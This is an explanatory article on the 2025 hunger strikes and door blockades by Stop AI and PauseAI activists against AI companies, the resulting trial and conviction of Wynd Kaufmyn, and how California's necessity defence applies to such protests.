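# The 2025 hunger strikes and protests at AI company offices against superintelligence

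## Who was protesting, and what they wanted stopped

In September 2025 three men went on hunger strike outside the offices of two artificial intelligence companies, Anthropic in San Francisco and Google DeepMind in London. They wanted the companies to stop trying to build AI systems more intelligent than people, because they believed such systems could cause human extinction. That February, activists had blocked the doors of OpenAI, and police had arrested three of them.

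Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, was the first to fast. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes him putting a folding chair near an entrance to Anthropic's building on 1 September and setting up a chalkboard announcing day one of the strike. Within a week, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet had begun fasting outside Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London are calling for an end* recounts a video call between San Francisco and London in which Reichstadter coached Sheremet on nutrition. By then, Trazzi had ended his fast on medical advice.

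Reichstadter called on Anthropic to stop outright. Trazzi asked only that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, say publicly that the company would halt work on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) if the other developers did the same.

### What the companies were trying to build

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work, though definitions vary by company. OpenAI's charter, which the protest group Stop AI (2025) quoted in a press release for a protest that July, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Stop AI's own definition is stricter. Its written proposal to governments describes AGI as more intelligent and more productive than any one human across all domains.

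Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, which defines it somewhat more loosely as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks.

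The protesters expected AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors, which then do the same. A company with a model that can do the work of its best researchers could run many copies at once to find better ways to train models, and the next model would be a better researcher. Stop AI places the "point of no return" at the point when AI is better than the best human expert at inventing new AI. Researchers disagree about how fast such a loop would run, since experiments take time and computing power is limited. But anyone who expects it to run fast has a reason to stop the work at AGI or earlier, which is why the protesters often used "AGI" and "superintelligence" almost interchangeably.

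The companies were open about their aims. OpenAI's charter is about building AGI, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a January 2025 blog post, *Reflections*, that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI and was starting to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. In an April 2025 technical paper on AGI safety, Google DeepMind researchers called it plausible that such systems would exist by 2030. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoided the term AGI. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote of "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which by most definitions is AGI or something past it. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026.

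### Why the protesters quoted the companies' leaders

The protesters drew much of their case for the danger from the people running the companies. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman had said in an interview that January that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". In a podcast interview later that year, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25%.

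To Reichstadter, these admissions meant that the developers now had to justify themselves. "This company is building technology that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk," he told The San Francisco Standard. He demanded, among other things, that Amodei explain what gave him the right to take that risk with other people's lives. Stop AI also argued in its July press release that developers bear the burden of proving absolute safety. Protesters can make this argument without settling the technical dispute over how dangerous AI is, as long as the builder concedes a serious risk and the public never agreed to bear it.

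The placards sometimes implied more than the quotations support. Altman was describing a worst case, alongside a best case he called almost too good to imagine. Amodei's range covered misuse by people and conflict between states as well as failures of the AI itself, and he took the remaining probability as the chance that things would go well. The 2023 statement did not commit anyone to stop building AI, and the company leaders who signed it held that the risk was a reason for careful developers to stay at the front. Stop AI's sourcing was also uneven. Its press release cites a timestamped recording for "lights out", but it cites a survey of AI researchers for another Altman line, that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world".

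### Stop AI and PauseAI

Two groups with similar names organised most of the street protests against AGI, and newspapers often confused them. PauseAI is the older. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put his job on hold to found it in Utrecht in May 2023, and its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. The group took its name from a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause in AI development. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the institute later became the group's largest single funder. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation.

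Stop AI grew out of a quarrel over breaking the law. Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner had both been involved in PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience: openly breaking a law, without violence, and accepting the legal consequences. PauseAI did not allow it. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two men founded Stop AI in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024. (The July 2025 press release lists a third co-founder, Derek Allen.)

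In the interview *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, Reichstadter said that Stop AI considers superintelligence too dangerous ever to build, while PauseAI thinks nobody should build it until they can do so safely. Stop AI argues that no experiment could show that a system smarter than humanity will stay safe forever, so no amount of research would justify lifting the ban. PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations and an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to approve large training runs. The ban on training more powerful systems would last until developers know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control.

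The two positions are closer than this suggests. PauseAI accepts that controlling such systems may be impossible, in which case its proposed ban on training them would be permanent. Both groups also use the same threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), roughly the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. PauseAI would apply the threshold to future training. Stop AI would have governments destroy existing models above it, and would then lower the limit to 10¹² operations for anything using neural networks.

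That lower figure looks like a mistake. Stop AI defends it by comparison with Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but the Watson figure is in operations per second, whereas a training limit counts total operations. Taken literally, a limit of 10¹² operations would outlaw networks that an ordinary laptop can train in seconds. Beyond superintelligence, the proposal would also ban all AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and let the members of a profession vote to keep AI tools out of their work.

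PauseAI and Stop AI both renounced violence, but they used different methods. PauseAI's demonstrators agree to a code of conduct that requires nonviolence and compliance with all applicable laws. In a typical PauseAI protest, members staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind in the summer of 2025, as Loubser reported in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*. Stop AI's members blocked entrances and chained doors, and expected to be arrested. The group also targeted people who shared many of its fears. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that in February 2025 a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at a conference of effective altruists, members of a movement that funds much AI safety work, and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer.

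To explain how its actions would bring about a ban, Stop AI cited research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth on campaigns against governments. It took from this research the idea that a movement almost always wins once 3.5% of a population takes part in peaceful protest. The group argued that arrests and blockades would spread the word until it reached that share in the United States, about 12 million people. It also claimed that a small group could stop AGI directly by repeatedly barricading company offices and data centres.

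The group was far short of 12 million. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* repeats a count by the technology news site The Register of four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers. PauseAI was larger, though still small for an international movement. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, its leaders da Rui and Fournes claimed in 2026 a presence in more than 15 countries, thousands of supporters and volunteers, and 300 people at its biggest protest, on less than $600,000 since 2023. Those figures exclude PauseAI US.

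The hunger strikes can't simply be attributed to either group. According to Morgan, Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 amid internal disputes; the group later wrote that it had removed him that year. If Morgan's date is right, Reichstadter was no longer a member when he began his fast outside Anthropic. He still recommended Stop AI's website to viewers of the interview on day 16, and some reporters continued to list his fast among the group's actions.

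### How a hunger strike is supposed to work

A hunger striker publicly refuses food in support of a demand. Reichstadter took water, vitamins and electrolytes but no calories. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, one critic of his protest wrote that such a fast can have two purposes, winning public attention and coercing someone into acting.

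A hunger strike draws attention by acting as what economists call a costly signal. Anyone can easily say that AI is an emergency, so listeners learn little from the statement about how firmly the speaker believes it. Going weeks without food is painful and dangerous, and few people would do it for a belief they held lightly. The strike shows only that the striker is sincere, but a passer-by, journalist or employee arriving for work may therefore take the claim more seriously and look into whether it is true, as the striker hopes.

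A hunger strike coerces a company through the threat of blame. If the company refuses the demand and the striker collapses or dies, the public may hold it responsible. The company gives way to avoid that blame, or out of conscience. This requires that the company be able to grant the demand, and that onlookers blame it more than they blame the person who chose to stop eating. The size of the demand also matters, because a chief executive can agree to a meeting far more easily than to closing down the company's main line of research.

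Which of these applies depends partly on how long the striker plans to fast. If the striker announces in advance that the fast will last, say, a week, the target can wait it out, so nearly all the pressure comes from the attention it attracts. In an open-ended fast, the danger to the striker grows each day until the striker stops or the target concedes something. Reichstadter's fast was open-ended. He told The San Francisco Standard that he would continue until Amodei agreed to meet him.

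### The events of 2025

Accounts differ on some dates. *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) dates the blockade of OpenAI's doors to 2024, but Transformer and Morgan date it to February 2025. Transformer reports that Altman was served a subpoena in October, while Goldman and Morgan report that it was in November.

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| February | Stop AI members block the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco; police arrest three, including Reichstadter |
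| June | PauseAI protests outside Google DeepMind in London |
| 25 July | Date of Stop AI's planned protest at OpenAI's office, under the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" |
| August | Reichstadter and Stop AI part ways |
| 1 September | Reichstadter begins his hunger strike outside Anthropic |
| About 5–6 September | Trazzi and Sheremet begin theirs outside Google DeepMind |
| About 11 September | Trazzi stops on medical advice; Sheremet continues |
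| About 30 September | Reichstadter ends his fast after 30 days |
| October | The Future of Life Institute publishes its call for a prohibition on superintelligence |
| November | An investigator for the protesters' public defender serves Altman with a subpoena on stage |
| 21 November | A San Francisco court postpones the blockade trial to 5 December; on the same day OpenAI locks down its offices after reported threats by Kirchner |
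| Early December | Police jail Reichstadter for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI |

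## The blockade of OpenAI's offices and the trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Stop AI began blockading OpenAI's offices in September 2024, five months before the protest that led to the trial. On a web page advertising a court date, Stop AI listed three actions for which Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter faced charges. On 12 September they blocked the road in front of OpenAI's building on Third Street in San Francisco. On 24 September and 21 October they blocked the entrance to another OpenAI office, on Florida Street. Levy may have been referring to these earlier blockades when dating the blockade of OpenAI's doors to 2024.

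The court had set a trial for 6 January 2025, though Stop AI expected a postponement. The two men planned to argue that they had acted out of necessity, because OpenAI was "building something that could kill everyone". Eleven months later they were still waiting for a trial and also faced charges over a third location, the front door of the Third Street headquarters.

### The chained doors

Stop AI announced before the February protest that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of OpenAI's doors, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. The group demanded that OpenAI be shut down, in addition to its usual demand for a ban on AGI. Some protesters also called for further investigation into the death of Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI employee who had accused the company of breaking copyright law. The county's medical examiner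 had ruled his death a suicide.

The protest took place on Saturday, 22 February 2025, when the offices were closed. According to the public broadcaster KQED, which photographed the protest, Kirchner told people through a bullhorn that the group would lock the doors and "put our bodies on the line". Reichstadter ran a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it, then sat down in front of the door with several others.

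One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report, describes her as a decades-long activist who has protested against nuclear weapons and American policy in Central America. She said she took up the issue of AI after learning from presentations that "the fate of humanity" was at stake, and sooner than most people would think.

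OpenAI called 911 and asked the police to remove the protesters. The fullest account of what followed is the prosecution's summary of the trial evidence in the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*. Officers told the protesters they were on private property and could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. When the protesters refused, the police cited them, and someone cut the chain from the door.

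FOX 11, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported three arrests for trespassing, whereas the District Attorney mentions only citations. Both accounts can be true, because police in California often arrest a person for a minor offence and then release them with a citation, a written order to appear in court.

The offices were closed, so the blockade can have delayed very little of OpenAI's work. ynet writes that the police wanted the protesters to let employees in, but KQED's account, which is closer to the event, says the offices were shut. The blockade's main effect was to draw attention, and Reichstadter later said that blocking the doors had "gotten attention around the world".

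Stop AI kept protesting outside OpenAI during 2025, including at the demonstration it called for 25 July. OpenAI did not comment to FOX 11 on the February protest and did not respond to KQED in December.

### The subpoena and the stay-away order

KQED reports that Reichstadter, Kirchner and Kaufmyn readily admitted preventing business at OpenAI and went to trial on minor charges to raise awareness of their cause. Stop AI said the case would be the first in which "a jury of normal people are asked about the extinction threat" from AI.

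The jury would have to hear evidence about the threat for that to happen, and the defendants wanted some of it from Sam Altman. While Altman was on stage with the basketball coach Steve Kerr at the Sydney Goldstein Theater in San Francisco in November 2025, a member of their defence team served him with a subpoena to appear as a witness. (KQED's report of 5 December supports the November date.) The incident made national news.

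Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On 21 November, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge. She also issued a warrant for Kirchner, who had missed a hearing.

A judge quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. On the first day of her trial, Kaufmyn said that her legal team hoped to issue it again, and that calling Altman would be "more than appropriate" if the court allowed a necessity defence. Altman's views on extinction would be relevant only if the jury could consider whether Kaufmyn was justified in sitting in front of a door and refusing to move, as well as whether she did so. The accounts of the trial and verdict do not mention any testimony from Altman.

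A judge had barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises after his earlier arrest, but on 3 December he announced on X that he would continue to protest there. The next day, police arrested him outside the headquarters for allegedly violating the order. San Francisco's county jail was still holding him without bond on 5 December, when the trial had been due to start. The court had by then postponed it to 29 January.

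That arrest put him in a different legal position than the blockades had. A person charged with trespass can usually wait for trial at home, but defying a judge's order gives the court a reason to keep him in custody, whatever the merits of the original case.

### The verdict and the sentence

Kaufmyn went on trial in San Francisco Superior Court in 2026, the first Stop AI member to be tried in the city. An hour before she was due in court, about 20 members of the group held a press conference on the steps of City Hall. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came. Kaufmyn said many people were probably watching the livestream, and blamed the low turnout on the court, which had ordered her to appear only the previous Thursday. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, urged people to take non-violent direct action against AI.

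It was a poor start, since the defendants had gone to trial for the publicity. The punishment later got much more attention than the trial had, with reports in Britain, Israel and elsewhere in the Middle East.

On 9 June 2026 the San Francisco District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, announced that the jury had convicted Kaufmyn on four charges. Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) lists the same four. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) leaves out the charge of interfering with a business.

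| Offence | California Penal Code | What the offence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering with a business | Section 602.1(a) | Deliberately obstructing a lawful business and refusing to leave when asked |
| Trespass with intent to interfere with a business | Section 602(k) | Entering property in order to obstruct or injure a lawful business |
| Unlawful assembly | Section 407 | Gathering with others to do something unlawful |
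| Refusing to disperse | Section 409 | Staying at a riot or an unlawful assembly after a lawful order to leave |

The District Attorney's office describes the last of these as refusing to disperse "at a riot", but the offence also covers unlawful assemblies. According to reports of the February protest, people were sitting down.

Jenkins presented the case as one about safety, saying the verdict rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end". She also praised the police for trying to accommodate the protest, and they did offer the protesters the pavement. She did not explain in her statement what the danger was. A chained door can trap people in a fire, but this was the front door of a closed office, and the protesters were sitting next to it. The prosecution's stronger and simpler argument was that the protesters stayed on private property after the police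 offered them a lawful place to stand a few feet away.

Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail and had guessed that she would get about 30 days. The court sentenced her to 14 days. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) reports that she began a seven-day term on Friday 14 August 2026. Al Bawaba explains the shorter figure as 14 days minus time already served, while ynet attributes it to California's rules for counting days in custody. Before she went in, she said that she was "not the one that should be in jail".

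Several outlets described Kaufmyn, by then 69, as the first person believed to have gone to jail for protesting against AI, but Reichstadter had been in jail eight months earlier over his protest at OpenAI. The claim is more plausible if it refers only to jail sentences after a conviction.

Kaufmyn stood trial without the other two defendants, Reichstadter and Kirchner. Reichstadter was free by the start of the trial and spoke at the press conference. It is unclear from reports of Kaufmyn's conviction why he was not tried with her, or whether prosecutors had dropped, settled or postponed his case. Kirchner was still missing when the trial opened, and Kaufmyn used the livestream to ask him to get in touch.

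### Necessity under California law

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity. This defence concedes that the defendant committed the offence but asks the jury to excuse it on the grounds that breaking the law prevented something worse. California's courts developed the defence without a statute, and they keep it narrow.

A recent statement of the rules comes from *People v. Hsiung*, a case about animal-rights activists that the California Court of Appeal decided on 30 April 2026, less than six weeks before the verdict on Kaufmyn. The text of the ruling in the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *People v. Hsiung* (2026) includes the standard jury instruction, under which defendants must prove that:

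1. they acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to themselves or someone else;
2. they had no adequate legal alternative;
3. their acts did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided;
4. they actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm;
5. a reasonable person would also have believed this in the circumstances;
6. they did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

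Before a jury can consider the necessity defence, the judge decides whether a reasonable jury could find the act justified, taking all the defence's evidence as true. If the evidence falls short on any of the six points, the judge may refuse to instruct the jury on necessity and may exclude evidence relevant only to that defence. In protest cases, this ruling often determines whether the jury hears about the protesters' cause in any detail.

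The requirement of an imminent emergency is probably the hardest to meet for anyone who blocks an AI company's door. Kaufmyn said in November 2025 that she and her co-defendants saw a "credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". But California courts have in mind more immediate dangers, such as starvation or an attack by other prisoners, which leave the defendant little time to do anything else. Nothing suggests that the danger was greater on 22 February than on the day before.

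Planning also counts against the defendant. Wayne Hsiung, the defendant in the animal-rights case, organised a 2018 protest in which several hundred activists went onto a Sonoma County egg farm, and he advised others who entered a duck farm in 2019. The activists had obtained legal advice, consulted a vet and trained volunteers beforehand. The Court of Appeal took an emergency to mean an unforeseen situation that calls for immediate action, and held that people who prepare so carefully are not responding to one. Stop AI had announced its sit-in, said how many people would risk arrest, and brought a chain and a padlock.

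The protesters' best answer is that the court should consider how soon the chance to prevent the harm will end, rather than how soon the harm will occur. Reichstadter compared the companies' work to being pushed towards a cliff when "no one knows how close that edge is". If AI passes a point after which people can no longer control it, the last chance to act could come well before anyone is hurt. Case law leaves some room for this argument. In 1998 a California court held that a homeless man charged with sleeping in a park was entitled to a necessity instruction, although lack of sleep is a continuing condition rather than a sudden one. But he had an immediate physical need and nowhere else to go that night. Stop AI would have had to show that its chance to prevent extinction was about to end, and its own spokesmen said they did not know when that would happen.

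**Legal alternatives.** Kaufmyn and her co-defendants could have moved to the pavement, lobbied legislators, sued, or demonstrated lawfully as PauseAI does. The protesters would reply that years of warnings had not slowed the companies down. California law gives some weight to failed attempts. In a 1974 case about a prison escape, the court accepted that a history of futile complaints could make another one pointless.

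The court in *Hsiung*, however, was skeptical of that argument. Hsiung said he had contacted the authorities dozens of times about cruelty on the farms. The court doubted that he had run out of options, because he had not used a procedure that lets a resident swear a complaint before a magistrate and obtain a search of the premises. Stop AI could point out that the law offers no such procedure against a company for building a dangerous AI system. But a court may well consider ordinary politics an adequate alternative, even when it is slow and likely to fail.

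Anti-nuclear protesters faced this problem in the 1980s. In *In re Weller* (1985), a group had trespassed at a plant that made nuclear missiles, and the court refused them the defence because they had not shown that they lacked an adequate alternative. *People v. Weber* (1984) dealt with demonstrators at the arms manufacturer General Dynamics and a navy submarine base. Their trial court had also refused to allow a necessity defence. Like Kaufmyn, they feared an enormous catastrophe at an uncertain date. Some of them fared much worse than she did. One was sentenced to 12 days in custody plus community service, but three others received six months, with between one and 45 days suspended.

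**Causal effect.** California's list of elements for the necessity defence does not separately address whether the act would have worked, but several of the elements raise the question. An act can hardly be necessary to prevent a harm if it has no realistic chance of preventing it. Locking one door of a closed office on a Saturday does not interrupt model training, which takes place in data centres, or stop OpenAI's competitors.

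Stop AI could argue that the blockade worked indirectly, by drawing attention, which fits the group's theory of how arrests lead to change. But this would undermine the legal claim that there was no alternative. If the blockade was meant to prevent extinction by persuading the public and the government, the court will ask why the protesters could not persuade them from the pavement. Arguing that the blockade directly obstructed dangerous work would avoid this problem, but only if the blockade stopped some of that work.

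The protesters have a strong argument on proportionality. The harm from a blocked door and a few hours of police time is trivial compared with the death of everyone alive, even if the chance of extinction is small. But this is not enough for the defence to succeed, because each element has to be satisfied separately.

**Belief and responsibility.** Few people would doubt that Kaufmyn sincerely believed in the danger. Altman's testimony might have helped show that a reasonable person would share her belief. Stop AI's members often cited his description of the worst case, as well as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 20%. A jury could find on such evidence that it is reasonable to fear extinction. But under the law, a reasonable person must also believe that the particular act, here chaining the door, was necessary to prevent it. Kaufmyn would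 easily have met the last element, that the defendant did not help to cause the emergency.

A prosecutor could also object that necessity rests on public policy, so courts refuse it where it would contradict a choice the law has already made. *Hsiung* cites the case of a defendant who committed crimes while demonstrating outside an abortion clinic and could not plead necessity because abortion was a protected right. Building AGI was not a protected right in that sense, but it was lawful, and a judge might hesitate to let a jury treat a lawful business as an evil that anyone may obstruct.

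It is unclear whether Kaufmyn's jury was allowed to consider any of this. The judge had not yet ruled when Gazetteer SF reported on the opening day. ynet writes that the jury was not persuaded that her fears justified breaking the law, which could mean that the jurors weighed the defence and rejected it, but could equally be a loose description of a guilty verdict. The District Attorney's announcement does not mention necessity, but quotes the trial prosecutor, Michael Foley, as saying that the jury "stayed focused on the facts of the case and the governing law". A judge who followed *Hsiung* would have had good grounds to keep the defence from the jury. Stop AI had gone to trial to have a jury deliberate on extinction, which did not happen if the judge excluded the defence.

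### When a mistaken belief in necessity can matter

Another part of *Hsiung* is more useful to protesters. The court held that Hsiung could not use the necessity defense, but it reversed two of his three convictions because it found that he should have been allowed to tell the jury he honestly thought he could.

The reasoning depends on the difference between general-intent and specific-intent crimes. For a general-intent crime, the prosecution must prove only that the defendant meant to do the act, so a person who deliberately refuses to leave private property is guilty even if they are convinced that the law allows them to stay. For a specific-intent crime, the prosecution must also prove a further purpose. Trespass under section 602(k) is a specific-intent crime because the defendant must have entered intending to injure property or interfere with a lawful business. In California, a good-faith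 mistake about the law is a defense to such a charge if it shows that the defendant lacked the required intent.

Hsiung had carried a written opinion from a law professor, Hadar Aviram, onto the egg farm. Aviram had concluded that someone rescuing sick animals there should be able to plead necessity successfully. A former federal prosecutor had given similar advice about the duck farm. The Court of Appeal said both were wrong, but that a jury might have found that Hsiung honestly relied on their advice and so had no criminal intent. The court therefore reversed his convictions for section 602(k) trespass and for conspiracy, and sent those charges back for a possible retrial. It upheld his conviction for refusing to leave, which is a general-intent offence.

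The jury convicted Kaufmyn under four provisions, including section 602(k). If she honestly believed that the law of necessity permitted the blockade, she had an argument under *Hsiung* for acquittal on that charge, even if the judge had ruled out necessity itself. There was some evidence of such a belief within the group. Stop AI had announced a necessity defence for the 2024 blockades before it chained the doors in 2025, and Reichstadter said just before he attached the chain, "We have the right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action".

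The argument also had problems. Kaufmyn would have needed to show her own belief, and Reichstadter's words are only indirect evidence of that. Hsiung had two legal opinions, while the reports on Stop AI mention none. Kirchner had invited bystanders to join an "act of civil disobedience", a phrase that normally implies knowingly breaking the law. Hsiung also knew that trespass is a crime, and the Court of Appeal did not treat that knowledge as ruling out the argument. But it required an honest belief that the law would excuse the trespass, and believing that trespassing was morally right is not enough to meet that requirement.

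Getting a legal opinion in advance might not be enough to protect future protesters. Simpson, in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, advises farm owners that an opinion written to order by an animal-rights lawyer would probably undermine a claim of good faith. Even a successful good-faith defence would have removed only part of Kaufmyn's conviction. *Hsiung* did not deal with unlawful assembly, refusing to disperse or the separate offence of interfering with a business. Refusing to disperse also looks much more like the charge on which Hsiung lost.

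It is unclear from the accounts of Kaufmyn's trial whether her lawyer, Mishaan, raised a mistake of law. If Mishaan asked for a jury instruction on it and the judge refused, Kaufmyn would have a ground for appeal on the section 602(k) charge.

The ruling was already under challenge when the jury reached its verdict. Roemer (2026), in *Can you trespass to save a chicken?*, reports that both Hsiung and California's Attorney General asked the state's Supreme Court to review it. Hsiung's side wanted a broader necessity defence. The Attorney General's office argued that the Court of Appeal had confused two doctrines and made "a belief in necessity" a defence, so that a defendant who knowingly commits a crime could escape conviction by appealing to their own sense of justice.

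This criticism is somewhat persuasive. Someone who chains a company's door shut to stop its work intends to obstruct the company, whatever they believe about their legal rights. The Court of Appeal avoided this conclusion by treating specific intent as something close to a dishonest purpose. It drew this idea largely from conspiracy cases, where courts have long required a corrupt agreement, but the idea applies less clearly to trespass.

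The Attorney General also asked the Supreme Court to depublish the opinion. Depublication would leave the outcome for Hsiung in place but prevent defendants in other cases from relying on the opinion. That could matter to Reichstadter, if the charges against him are still open, because he said at the door, in front of a reporter, that he believed in a right of necessity.

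## The hunger strikes outside Anthropic

In February 2025, police told Guido Reichstadter that he could keep protesting against OpenAI from the public pavement, but he stayed at the door. In September he began a hunger strike on the pavement outside Anthropic's headquarters, at 500 Howard Street in San Francisco. This time he was breaking no obvious law, and he continued for a month.

### Thirty days on Howard Street

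Reichstadter had worked in the jewellery business in Florida for 20 years. Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, writes that he put that career on hold and moved to San Francisco in 2022 to warn people about AI. Morgan writes that he first came to the city in 2024, after he met Sam Kirchner. The later date fits better with his history. In April 2022 he fasted for two weeks outside the office of the mayor of Miami-Dade County, demanding that she declare a climate emergency. Wilkins, in *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic’s Headquarters*, writes that he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington that June to protest against the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. ChatGPT, which made his fears about AI concrete, came out only at the end of 2022.

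The Verge gives 31 August as the day he stopped eating, while other outlets say the fast began on 1 September. Both are right, since The San Francisco Standard reports that he ate dinner on 31 August and sat down outside Anthropic the next day. Counting from 1 September, the thirtieth day was 30 September.

Each day he changed the number on his chalkboard and talked to passersby. By the eighth day he was sitting hunched in a wheeled walker with a seat, according to a local news story excerpted in Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*. He was drinking water that a construction worker from Anthropic's building had given him. A day later he said he was "holding up okay".

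Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who had met him at a demonstration about three months earlier, sat with him in the second week and said she might start her own fast. She worried about jobs, privacy and data centres' energy use, as well as the larger danger.

### The statement and the letter

Reichstadter posted a statement on X on 3 September, and it also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI write. He called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions", to repair the harm they had already done, and to do everything in their power to end the race towards more powerful general AI. He also wanted them to make sure the public knew how urgent the danger was. He urged everyone else who understood the risk to "act as if this emergency is real".

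The statement is vague about the harm already done. Zhou offers a possible example. Five days before the fast began, Anthropic had reported that criminals were using its AI model, Claude, for hacking and extortion. The 17 victims included health-care companies and emergency services. Reichstadter himself spoke to Zhou about future harm, arguing that if a company releases a model that can design biological weapons, someone will find a way around the safeguards.

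His letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more specific. Reichstadter told Zhou that he had asked Amodei to stop developing the technology and to do all he could to stop the global race. If Amodei would not, Reichstadter wanted him to meet face to face and explain why he felt he had the right to put society in danger.

It is uncertain whether Amodei read it. Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) reports that Reichstadter said he had delivered it to Amodei's desk, but The San Francisco Standard reports that he handed it to a security guard in the lobby. Both outlets say he delivered it on the first day of the protest, whereas Zhou gives 2 September. Reichstadter may have counted 2 September as the first day because 1 September was Labor Day, a public holiday.

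Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop frontier development whatever its rivals did. The San Francisco Standard implies otherwise by writing that Michaël Trazzi in London, "like Reichstadter", wanted a halt if other companies paused too. But none of the three demands the article lists for Reichstadter includes that condition.

Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to halt without waiting for a treaty, despite the usual objection that a company's competitors would carry on. He said nobody knew how long a treaty would take, and the decisive breakthrough might already be "sitting in the minds of one of these engineers". He also asked Anthropic to use its resources to press for international negotiations, and told Zhou that the world's superpowers should jointly prohibit advanced AI.

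This reasoning is convincing only if a halt at Anthropic would delay that breakthrough. If the company's engineers, customers and investors moved to a rival, the halt might do little more than change who builds the system. The case is stronger if a leading developer that stopped, and then spent its money campaigning, would make a treaty more likely. Reichstadter asked for both the halt and the campaigning, so the second demand helps justify the first.

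He also wanted a narrower halt than the ban proposed by Stop AI, the group he co-founded. He objected to "fully general superhuman systems" and told Business Insider that "great things could be done with very limited systems". By that standard, Anthropic could have kept building AI for particular tasks, but it would have had to give up most of what it was founded to do.

"My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," Reichstadter told Wilkins on the ninth day, in an interview for *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*. Amodei could therefore end the fast by giving an explanation, without changing anything at the company. Reports differ on what Reichstadter would have accepted, but none made halting Anthropic's research a condition for ending the fast. Business Insider writes that he would stay until the company responded to his concerns, Wilkins that he would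 stay until Amodei acknowledged him, and The San Francisco Standard that he would go on until Amodei agreed to a meeting.

Amodei had already explained in essays and interviews why he was building powerful AI, but Reichstadter thought Amodei owed him the explanation "to my face". In a meeting, Reichstadter could have raised the objection he cared about most and pressed Amodei on it, whereas in an essay Amodei could choose which objections to answer.

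### Why he chose Anthropic

Anthropic seemed an odd target because former OpenAI executives had founded it in 2021 with an emphasis on safety research, and Amodei had dismissed "AGI" as a marketing term. Reichstadter argued that nobody could tell from the company's expansion whether its leaders were truly frightened of AGI. Anthropic had just raised $13 billion, Wilkins notes, and co-founder Benjamin Mann had predicted AGI as early as 2027 or 2028.

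The company's reputation also gave Reichstadter more grounds for an appeal. During a video call with Denys Sheremet, who was fasting in London, he told the biblical story of Abraham bargaining with God to spare Sodom if it contained ten righteous people. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. He hoped to reach the staff as well as the chief executive.

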